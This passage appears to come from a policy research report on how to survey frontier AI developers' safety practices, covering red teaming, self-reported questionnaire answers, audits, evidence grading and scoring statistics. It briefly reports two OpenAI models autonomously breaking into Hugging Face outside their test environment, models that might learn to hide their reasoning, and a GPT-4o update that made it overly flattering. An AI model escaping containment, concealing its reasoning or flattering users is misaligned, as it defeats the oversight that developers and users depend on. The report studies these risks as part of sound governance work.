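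The numbers in the tests, such as six months or 72 hours, are partly arbitrary. The first interviews should show whether they are realistic. Changing them once the survey has begun would make editions hard to compare.

### Rewriting "does red teaming"

A company could honestly answer yes to "Do you do red teaming?" if one employee spent an afternoon trying to get a model to misbehave. The GovAI wording is better because it specifies outside teams and testing before deployment, but it leaves open who counts as an outsider, how much time they need, which version they test and whether anyone acts on what they find.

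The survey could replace the vague item with two activities:

- Outside red teaming: for every frontier model, people from outside the company spent at least ten working days in total attacking the release version, or one with the same safeguards, before release. Apart from their fee, they had no financial or governance ties to the company.
- Acting on the results: before release, staff fixed each serious problem that the outsiders had found or recorded who had accepted the remaining risk, and why.

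Four invented developers show the difference.

| Developer | What it did | "Does red teaming" | Outside red teaming | Acting on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Employees attacked the model for an afternoon | Yes | No | No |
| B | Outsiders attacked it for three weeks, starting after release | Yes | No | No |
| C | Outsiders attacked it for three weeks before release, but nobody read their report until afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
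| D | Outsiders did the same, and staff dealt with every serious problem first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original question would produce an adoption rate of 100%, while the new items produce rates of 50% and 25%. Developer B's testing may have been useful, and if several companies test after release, the survey should have a separate item for it. But each new item takes up interview time, and three items on red teaming would give it three times the weight of a single-item activity in any total.

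### Activities nobody performs

A list built from observed practice can't include an activity that no company does, and this is its most serious limit. If the GovAI survey was right that no laboratory had an internal audit team, a 2023 survey that recorded only what laboratories did would have had no item for one, and a laboratory could have done everything on the list without having such a team. This is a bigger weakness for a young industry facing new dangers than it was for software security, because the missing activities may be the most important ones.

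Interviewers can ask what employees have planned, tried and abandoned, or failed to get approved. This takes little effort and probably turns up good ideas, but it misses practices that nobody at the developer has considered. Surveys can also draw practices from other industries, as SaferAI did for its criteria. Banks, for example, commonly have internal auditors. Some of these practices will not suit AI developers, and interviews won't show which.

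A third approach is to work backwards from incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. The survey team could ask what would have prevented the break-in or revealed it sooner, then check whether any developer does it. These survey items would address real failures, but only after they had happened, and only if enough details became public.

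All of these sources could supply a separate list of proposed activities, which assessors would look for at every company even if they expected to find none. BSIMM is a partial precedent because it includes activities with a count of zero, but its team normally starts from work it has come across in the field, while a list of proposals would include ideas nobody had tried.

The list would need a rule for adding practices, since the GovAI respondents alone suggested 50 beyond the original 50. Each proposed practice might need a published argument and a test as precise as those in the table above. It would not count toward companies' totals until assessors first observed it in use and moved it to the main list. The team could drop a proposal after three editions if no company had adopted it and the argument for it had weakened.

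Critics could fairly object that choosing which proposals to include is a way of telling companies what to do. Keeping the proposals separate doesn't remove that judgement, but readers who want only the record of current practice can ignore it. A result of "0 of 10" is also a finding. A regulator deciding whether to require internal audits would learn more from that figure than from a list that never mentioned audits.

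### When the law requires an activity

Governments have begun to make some of these activities compulsory. Their rules differ even on a single activity, such as evaluation by outsiders.

| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
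| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it also relies on disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Yes, a yearly audit of large developers' compliance |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audits that distinguish Illinois's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their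 laws.

The EU code excuses a company from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find suitable evaluators. The AI Act's duties have applied to model providers since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

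Once the law requires an activity, its adoption rate should approach 100% among the companies the law covers, and the survey item should no longer distinguish between them. The change may be small at first, because legislators have mostly copied what leading developers were already doing. SB 53 states that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and CSIS found that state bills close to industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. New requirements will therefore probably raise adoption most among companies that were behind.

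A legal duty can also be much narrower than the activity it resembles. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties to assess risks, so a company that explained why it uses none could apparently comply. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI break-in. A company could therefore have a similar break-in, report nothing and still get credit for a survey item that asked only about legally required reports.

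Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California normally allows 15 days, New York allows 72 hours, and the EU code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm. The survey needs its own definition and deadline, or the same conduct could score 1 in one place and 0 in another.

Assessors also should not assume that a company obeys the law. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing for stronger rules, but the act does not in fact provide for routine inspections. It does prohibit materially false statements about compliance, which makes a company's public claims somewhat more credible. The Illinois audits should provide better evidence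 from 2028.

Compulsory activities should therefore stay on the list, each marked with the law that requires it, the date the duty began and the companies it covers. Readers could then see whether a rise in adoption came before or after the law. The timing matters because a company may put less effort into something it has to do, as the hospital research on security spending suggested. The Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI. If Congress passes one, readers could also use the marks to see which developers kept up the activities that states had required.

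## Collecting evidence when companies describe themselves

An assessor with a precisely worded description of a practice knows what to look for, but someone still has to find out whether a company does it. The easiest way is to send the company a questionnaire. The answers are self-report, meaning information from the company that nobody else has checked. Weir and colleagues describe how BSIMM's assessors do more, interviewing about 20 people at each firm.

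The Future of Life Institute has sent frontier developers a questionnaire and published the answers in full, so outsiders can see where the method did and didn't work.

### Who answered the institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute emailed its 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. The published version has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of models, and nine on safety teams, frameworks and other practices. None is about protecting model weights. Most questions are multiple choice, with room for comments. The institute told companies it would publish everything, asked them not to include confidential information, and let them skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient.

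Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had taken part in earlier editions. The previous survey also received five replies, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but it covered only eight companies, so the response rate fell from 63% to 56%.

The institute cannot independently verify what companies claim, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

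### Five ways the answers can mislead

The four companies that did not reply averaged 0.58 points in the institute's index, compared with 1.83 for the five that did. Replying accounts for part of this gap, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators and gives the graders more evidence to reward. But companies with fewer safety practices to report are probably also less willing to fill in a safety questionnaire. If so, safety practices will be more common among the companies that reply than among frontier developers as a whole.

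Companies can also decline to answer individual questions. Four reported outside testing before release, but only two said how long any tester had access to the model, and both chose "more than two weeks". Four described their technical safety teams, but only one gave a number of staff, "10+". Two skipped the rest of the whistleblowing section by replying that nothing had changed since last year.

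Companies can give flattering answers to survey questions. The institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind ticked the box saying it had modified the model further and described every change in its documentation. But it explained in the comments that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in that model's card. It considered the older Gemini 3.0 Pro its last new flagship, and that model's documentation did describe the changes. Yet when asked about outside testing, it answered about 3.1 Pro.

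Google DeepMind deserves credit for disclosing this, but anyone who counted only the ticked boxes would have concluded that its newest model had documentation it lacked. The published table also prints this answer twice. Only one of the five companies makes Gemini, so another company's answer seems to be missing.

A company can misreport its own practices because it doesn't know about them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers try to avoid rewarding or punishing this text during training, because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI endorsed this principle in the survey but added that it had recently found "limited accidental" grading of chains of thought in some released models, and had fixed it. Before that discovery, its staff could have told a surveyor in good faith that it never graded chains of thought.

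Executives may know even less about how customers use their companies' systems. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the possible role of the company's system in an American strike on Iran, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

A company may read a survey question differently from the people who wrote it. The institute asked whether independent organisations, with no financial or governance ties to the company, had tested its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said yes and named eight organisations it works with. In a follow-up answer, it listed only three as having no financial ties: the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and METR. METR had not directly evaluated the model in question, GPT-5.5, because it lacked the capacity. On the strictest reading, OpenAI's list therefore contains only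 two independent testers of that model, the two government institutes.

Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and told the institute that the payments never depend on their conclusions. Meta's list includes Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025. Whether these testers count as independent depends on the definition of "financial tie". The sample activity on outside red teaming in the previous section allows a fee but no other financial ties, so testers who receive only a fee would qualify and Scale AI would not.

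It was even unclear which model companies should describe. The institute asked about each company's most capable public model but printed an outdated list that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sensibly ignored the list and answered for newer models, but a company that followed it would have described an older one.

A company may describe its policy instead of what it does. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework and linked to the framework and a model card. The model card is relevant evidence because it describes tests the company carried out. The framework only states what the company promised to do, and the question was whether it had done so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction when it describes such frameworks as setting out measures that developers "intend to implement".

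An assessor who reads only a company's whistleblowing policy can miss how the company acts in practice. The institute found that Meta's policy was of reasonable quality but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

### What the companies admitted and what they left out

The answers also contain more unflattering information than one might expect, since the companies knew the survey would be published. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent testing before release. Another company has less stringent requirements for internal use than for public release. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after it was in broad internal use, and that it has no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeds OpenAI's own threshold for unacceptable risk.

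OpenAI also said that it had not tried training GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, which would test how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. It argued that this was unnecessary because it does not release the model's weights, and said it had instead tested versions without the usual refusals. This answer is useful because readers can see what OpenAI omitted and why.

Most of these admissions came from questions with several specific options, such as whether outside testing finished before or after broad internal use. It is harder to give a vague answer when choosing between "before" and "after" than when choosing "Other" and writing a reply. OpenAI chose "Other" when the institute asked what testing it requires before broad internal use. It wrote about the risks of models with strong hacking abilities, its plans to speed up work on safeguards, and a system that monitors its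 internal coding agents. The monitoring system may well be valuable, but OpenAI did not say what tests a model has to pass.

Other companies gave shorter answers that also avoided the question. When asked why its whistleblowing policy was private, Meta described the policy and linked to a public summary but gave no reason. Two companies said they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks but left blank the space for what was still missing. Anthropic answered a question about its emergency response capabilities with links to three sources, so readers must work out which of the capabilities it has.

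A practice survey could require companies to choose an answer and comment on it. The choice would make the question harder to avoid, and the comment would leave room for corrections like Google DeepMind's. The survey could also accept a link only if the company named the relevant page and passage.

### Evidence from factories, hospitals and defence contractors

Other fields offer some evidence of how misleading self-reports can be. The World Management Survey, an academic study of how factories, hospitals and other organisations are run, compares managers' opinions of their own firms with the judgement of trained interviewers. The interviewers ask open questions, such as how a factory tracks its performance, and keep asking for examples until they can score the answer against written criteria. They don't know the firm's financial performance, and the managers don't know they are being scored.

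In their study, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and their colleagues found that firms that interviewers scored higher tended to be more productive. The managers' own ratings had little or no relationship with productivity. This suggests that managers are poor judges of their own firms even when they have no obvious reason to lie.

A survey of AI developers could copy the open questions, but it probably could not hide the scoring for long, because it would publish its list of activities. Ten companies that follow each other closely would soon learn which answers the interviewers wanted. They would find it harder to prepare for a request to describe a recent release in detail, especially if the interviewer chose the release.

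The evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit founded by large employers, asks hospitals which safety practices they follow. A 2009 study by Kernisan and colleagues found no significant relationship between hospitals' scores and deaths among their patients. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, or they may have answered truthfully about practices that made little difference to deaths. Deaths may also be too crude a measure to show the benefit. The study can't separate these explanations, so it gives more reason to doubt self-reported scores as a measure of safety than to suspect hospitals of dishonesty.

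The clearest cases of false scores come from American defence contractors. The Department of Defense had many of them score their own compliance with a list of cybersecurity requirements and report the result. In 2025, MORSECORP settled a case with the Justice Department that was partly about such a score. The company had reported a nearly perfect score, but a consultant later told it that the true score was far below zero, on a scale that allows negative scores. MORSECORP then took almost a year to correct the figure.

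The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money and gives insiders who report them a share of what the government recovers. But settlements come only from cases that someone noticed and prosecutors pursued, so we can't tell from them how common false scores are. The department has since introduced a certification scheme in which outside assessors check some contractors.

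### What each remedy costs and which errors it removes

No single method deals with all five errors, and the most expensive one isn't always the most useful.

| Remedy | Cost | Errors it reduces most | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended interviews | An hour or two per person, plus training for interviewers | Flattering answers and misread questions | A well-rehearsed spokesperson |
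| Several informants per firm | About a month's work per firm at BSIMM's scale | Ignorance, and policies reported as conduct | Anything that none of them knows |
| Inspection of records | Several days per firm, plus secure access | Policies reported as conduct | Work that left no record, and records chosen to impress |
| Confidential staff surveys | Low, if the firm lets surveyors contact its staff | Flattering answers | Practices that only a few employees know about |
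| Spot checks | Low once assessors have access | Records chosen to impress | Rare failures |
| Outside audit | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | All except refusal, if the auditor has enough access | Deliberate fraud, in all but the deepest audits |
| Legal penalties | Low for the survey, high for the government | Deliberate lies | Honest mistakes |

Interviewing several people at a company is probably the best first step, because engineers can correct a manager's sincere but mistaken account, as developers do in BSIMM assessments. The interviewer should choose some of the engineers, because a company that picks them all can send only those who know the official answer.

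Confidential staff surveys can reach many more people, but their reliability depends on whether employees feel safe answering honestly. Three companies told the Future of Life Institute which concerns their whistleblowing policies cover. Two included discrepancies between public claims and internal practices, and the third did not. An employee of the third company might reasonably hesitate to tell a surveyor that one of its public claims was false. If a safety team is small, even an anonymous answer could identify its author, so the survey should report only company-wide totals.

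Spot checks make exaggeration risky for a company, even though an assessor inspects only some of its claims. Suppose a company claims 50 activities and ten of those claims are wrong. If an assessor picks ten claims at random and inspects their records, the chance of finding at least one wrong claim is about 92%. If only two of the 50 are wrong, the chance falls to about 36%. Ten checks will therefore probably catch widespread exaggeration, but they can't show that every remaining answer is correct.

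Legal penalties for false answers might make companies more careful about what they claim, but also less willing to claim anything. A lawyer may advise a company to leave a voluntary questionnaire blank, and the survey would then have a missing answer instead of a false one. Penalties work better where companies have to answer, as they do under government contracts or disclosure laws.

### How deep an audit has to go

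*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for checking frontier developers. It proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their internal use of models, their security and how they make decisions about safety. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or certify products, such as Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, and could gain from more demand for audits. But the paper openly describes what a cheap audit would miss.

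It defines four levels of assurance. The costs below are loose estimates, which the authors give "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents and a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
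| 2. Moderate | Months; decision records, test logs and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
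| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable, level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and the other two levels would take longer.

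Level 1 would not be enough for a practice survey. Its auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so they could confirm that a rule exists without learning whether staff follow it. Level 2 comes much closer to BSIMM's standard. Its auditors read release checklists and records of decisions, then interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. They could find, for example, that the company followed its approval process for a particular release.

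At these prices, level 2 audits of ten developers would cost at least $10 million. A survey could be much cheaper because it wouldn't need the months of technical work that an audit includes, such as repeating the company's own tests and trying to break its safeguards. To find out whether a company tested a model before release, an assessor only needs to see dated results and talk to the people who produced them. However, this wouldn't show whether the company did the testing well.

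Companies have good reasons not to send their incident reports to outsiders, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one firm considers buying another. They also suggest that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, which is accepted practice in financial auditing. To find what a company has left out, they propose sampling logs at random, comparing its public and private documents, and providing protected channels for whistleblowers.

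An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Other industries commonly limit any one client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. There are so few of these developers that a single firm might end up auditing the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, and they want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

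### The auditors promised by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines for it in December. By 31 December, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

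Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start without settled rules to check against.

External auditors may have a narrower task than a practice survey. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The planned controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. This is an important risk, but an auditor could investigate it thoroughly without asking about whistleblowers or whether the company has ever practised withdrawing a model.

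"Has hired an external auditor" is a poor survey item. All six companies could qualify in January, although one might have given its auditor three weeks of access to a public interface and another several months of access to its internal records. A better item would specify what the auditor could see and whether it has reported to the board. If companies let assessors read the auditors' reports, the survey could avoid repeating some of the auditors' work.

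The accord could at least produce information about xAI, which recently stopped providing it. The company did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, but its owner has promised an auditor. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not signed the accord.

### One activity, four grades of evidence

A survey of ten developers will probably have to accept evidence of varying quality, but it can grade the evidence for each answer. Grading makes a difference, for example, for the sample activity "Rehearse withdrawing a model", which requires a timed drill within the past 12 months.

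The developer in this table is invented.

| Grade | Evidence | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public claim | The company's website states that it can withdraw any model "within hours" | The company claims to have the ability, but may never have practised |
| 2. Specific answer | The head of safety confirms in writing that staff held a live drill on 14 May | The company has made a dated claim that someone could check |
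| 3. Matching accounts | In separate interviews, an engineer and a customer support manager describe the same drill; the engineer recalls that the team forgot an internal coding tool | The drill almost certainly took place, but nobody is sure how long it took |
| 4. Inspected record | Deployment logs show that the drill began at 10:05, that customers were back on the old model by 13:40, and that the internal tool followed at 09:20 the next day | Customers waited 3 hours 35 minutes, but the full withdrawal took 23 hours 15 minutes |

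The company gets credit for the drill because its staff held it and recorded the time. But the logs show that its public claim was true only for customers. One option in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire was that the company had successfully tested, within the past 12 months, whether it could withdraw a model within 12 hours, including from internal use. This company would have failed that test, and its head of safety might not have known.

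The companies' actual answers to that question reached only the first two grades. One company ticked all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a full live drill in the past 12 months, which is a specific but unverified claim. OpenAI did not say whether it had held a drill. It described its ability to withdraw models and gave an example from the previous year, when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

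OpenAI's example is in some ways better evidence than a drill, because the company withdrew the update from real users. But the activity as worded covers only drills, and "last year" may fall outside the 12-month limit. The survey would need a rule that a real withdrawal counts if staff recorded the date and how long it took.

Only grades 3 and 4 should count as observed, because grade 2 is still self-report, however precise the question. Inspecting records for every activity at every company would be too expensive, so assessors could rely on matching accounts for most activities and inspect records for a random sample. They should always ask for the record for activities where a mistake could be especially dangerous, such as controlling who can copy model weights.

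## Scoring and comparing about ten companies

With only about ten companies, one missing or mistaken answer can noticeably change a result, so the survey team has to handle such answers more carefully than BSIMM does.

### Nine invented developers

In this invented example, developers A to E let assessors interview staff and inspect records, while F to I did not reply. The split matches the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which five of nine companies answered. The six activities come from the sample list earlier in the report.

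The table uses 1s and 0s, as BSIMM does, but adds a question mark for cases that the evidence doesn't settle, including a company's unsupported claims. A 0 requires enough evidence to conclude that the company does not meet the test.

| Developer | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Pays outsiders to beat safeguards | Two approvals to copy weights | Assesses risk before internal use | Independent power to stop a release | Rehearses withdrawing a model | Total |
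|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 2 to 3 |
| F | ? | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 to 6 |
| G | ? | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 to 5 |
| H | ? | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 to 5 |
| I | ? | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 to 5 |
| **Adoption (of 9)** | 4 to 8 | 3 | 3 to 7 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 7 | |

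Five of the nine developers took part, and four of those five test for dangerous capabilities. Adoption across all nine is therefore between 44% (4 of 9) and 89% (8 of 9), depending on how many of the four that did not take part also test. Counting those four as a "no" gives 44%, and leaving them out gives 80%. Reporting either figure alone would present a guess about four companies as a finding.

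The second column has no question marks because a company qualifies only if it publishes its payments, and an assessor can check that from outside for all nine. Activities like this are especially useful when some companies won't cooperate.

We can narrow the range by assuming that silent companies do no more than the others, which is probably true for the reasons in the previous section. If at most 80% of the four silent companies test for dangerous capabilities, then at most three do, and the upper limit falls to 7 of 9. Readers who reject the assumption can use the wider range.

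The ranges also guard against false trends. Suppose F takes part in the next edition and turns out to test its models. The number of observed cases rises from four to five, but F may have been testing all along, so the increase doesn't show a change in the industry.

### Why a zero should not mean "we don't know"

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published. A company got a zero if its documents did not show that it had kept a promise or if the researchers found no relevant documents. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score there was 17%. Some companies may have kept their security measures private, so the 17% is closer to a lower limit on what companies do than an estimate.

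Scoring silence as zero makes more sense in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues than in a survey of practice, because the index measures disclosure.

The same problem is harder to see when experts assign grades. When the Future of Life Institute's experts graded governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The final grade combines these two interpretations of the same lack of evidence.

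Some activities don't apply to every company. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The average was 92% for all 16 companies and 84% for the eight to which the promise applied. A practice survey should mark such cases "not applicable" and exclude the company from that activity's adoption rate. For example, rehearsing the withdrawal of a model makes little sense for a developer whose customers have already downloaded it.

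### Sampling error and assessors' mistakes

Opinion polls have a margin of error because the people who answer may differ by chance from everyone else. If nine developers were a random sample from thousands, an adoption rate of about 50% would have a margin of roughly 33 percentage points either way. But the margin shrinks when the sample includes most of the population. The usual correction multiplies it by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the total number of companies and n the number surveyed. With nine out of ten companies, this reduces the margin to about 11 points, and with all ten it is zero.

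The correction assumes that companies are missing at random. The example used a range instead because the silent companies chose not to answer.

A survey that covers every developer also has little need for a significance test like the one the BSIMM team used to compare banks with software vendors. If three of five American developers rehearse withdrawing a model and one of the four others does, that is the difference between the groups this year. Chance matters only if someone wants to predict what future developers will do or explain why the groups differ.

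Assessors can still make mistakes when a survey covers every company. One wrong judgement moves an adoption rate by 11 points in a survey of nine companies, compared with less than one point among BSIMM's 111. If each judgement has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all nine judgements about an activity are right is only 39%. Rare activities also tend to look too common. If only one of the nine companies does something, assessors will on average record 1.7, because they might wrongly credit any of the other eight but can miss only one.

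Errors also distort totals. If two companies carried out the same 30 activities from a list of 60, that 10% error rate would make their recorded totals differ by four or more nearly three times in ten, and a ranking would put one above the other even though they do the same things.

Real error rates may be higher. Two of the researchers on the White House study scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. They disagreed on an average of about seven indicators per company. The whole team discussed every disagreement before settling the scores, so the final scores are probably better than either researcher's first attempt. Still, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic met 24, and a one-point lead could easily have been reversed.

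### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two assessors who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the statistic Weir and colleagues used, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each assessor says yes. In the example below, two assessors separately judge ten activities at five developers, making 50 judgements each. The first list mixes common and rare activities, and the second contains activities that nearly all developers perform.

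| | Mixed list | Common activities only |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 40 |
| Both say no | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Share of yes answers from each assessor | 50% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11 |

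The assessors agree 80% of the time in both cases, but with the second list that is slightly less than they would agree by chance. They never agree on a "no", so they can't reliably identify the companies that lack an activity.

This also happens with real data. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges checked research plans for ethical problems. They agreed on more than 90% of the plans, yet kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were sound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that kappa is undefined, rather than perfect, if both assessors say yes to everything.

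Kappa is also unstable in small samples. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports a weighted kappa of 0.74 for two raters who scored seven items. Agreement on one more item would have raised it to 0.87. A separate kappa for each activity, based on nine or ten companies, would be almost as unstable. It would be better to calculate one for each practice area or for the whole list, and to publish the plain percentage of agreement next to it.

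The White House study did not report kappa, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Companies met about 53% of the indicators in the final scores. If each researcher initially said yes at about that rate, they would have agreed by chance about 50% of the time, and kappa was about 0.51. The paper calls its agreement "substantial", but 0.51 is "moderate" on a widely used scale.

Weir and colleagues' improvement from 0.51 to 0.89 was in sorting BSIMM activities into categories, not in judging firms, but it shows what kind of rule helps. For instance, the raters had disagreed over whether work that developers share with the security group counts as the developers' own, and decided that it doesn't. An AI survey would need similar rules, such as one for whether a test run jointly with a contractor counts as an outside test.

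Part of their improvement may have come from remembering the discussion, since they sorted the same 121 activities again. A survey team should test its revised rules on a company that the assessors haven't yet discussed. Two teams could then assess two of the ten developers separately, each choosing its own interviewees. With 60 activities per developer, that would provide 120 pairs of judgements. High agreement wouldn't prove the judgements were right, because both teams might have heard the same well-rehearsed account.

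### How weights change the order

Companies A and B each have four activities in the invented survey, but mostly different ones. To say which company is ahead, someone has to decide how much each activity matters.

One reader may worry mainly about criminals misusing a model after its release, while another may worry about thieves stealing the weights and about models causing harm inside the company.

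| Activity | Weight for misuse | Weight for theft and internal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 30 | 15 |
| Pays outsiders to beat safeguards | 25 | 5 |
| Two approvals to copy weights | 5 | 30 |
| Assesses risk before internal use | 5 | 30 |
| Independent power to stop a release | 15 | 15 |
| Rehearses withdrawing a model | 20 | 5 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, and they produce very different rankings of the five companies that took part.

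| Rank | Misuse | Theft and internal harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (90) | B (90) |
| 2 | C (60) | E (60 to 65) |
| 3 | B (55) | C (50) |
| 4 | D (50) | A (40) |
| 5 | E (10 to 30) | D (20) |

A drops from first to fourth, and E rises from last to second. C could also come first if paying outsiders and requiring two approvals had most of the weight. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) presents a method for finding the weights that put a chosen country as high as possible in an international index. A survey team could do the same for a company it favours, so it should fix any weights before it sees the data.

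A does everything D does and two things more, so D can never rank above A, whatever the weights. Wan and colleagues found nearly the same relationship between two real companies. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did and more, except for OpenAI's bug bounty for AI flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. The conclusion that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI is therefore much safer than most conclusions drawn from rankings.

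Published weights can also mislead readers about which activities decide the result. Testing for dangerous capabilities has the largest weight in the first set, but A, B, C and D all do it, so it has no effect on their order. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) found that the stated weights in existing indices hardly ever match how much each item influences the scores.

A small change in weights can alter the ranking of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, who gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of governance, where it scored 49% against OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three parts sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. A weight of 18% would be defensible. Leaving governance out altogether would be hard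 to defend, but it would put OpenAI ahead by 33% to 29% and move G42 from third to fifth.

### Recalculating the Future of Life Institute's grades

Rounding can change a ranking even when the weights stay the same. The table below converts the Future of Life Institute's published letter grades for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud back into points and averages them.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
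| Risk assessment | F (0) | F (0) |
| Current harms | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) |
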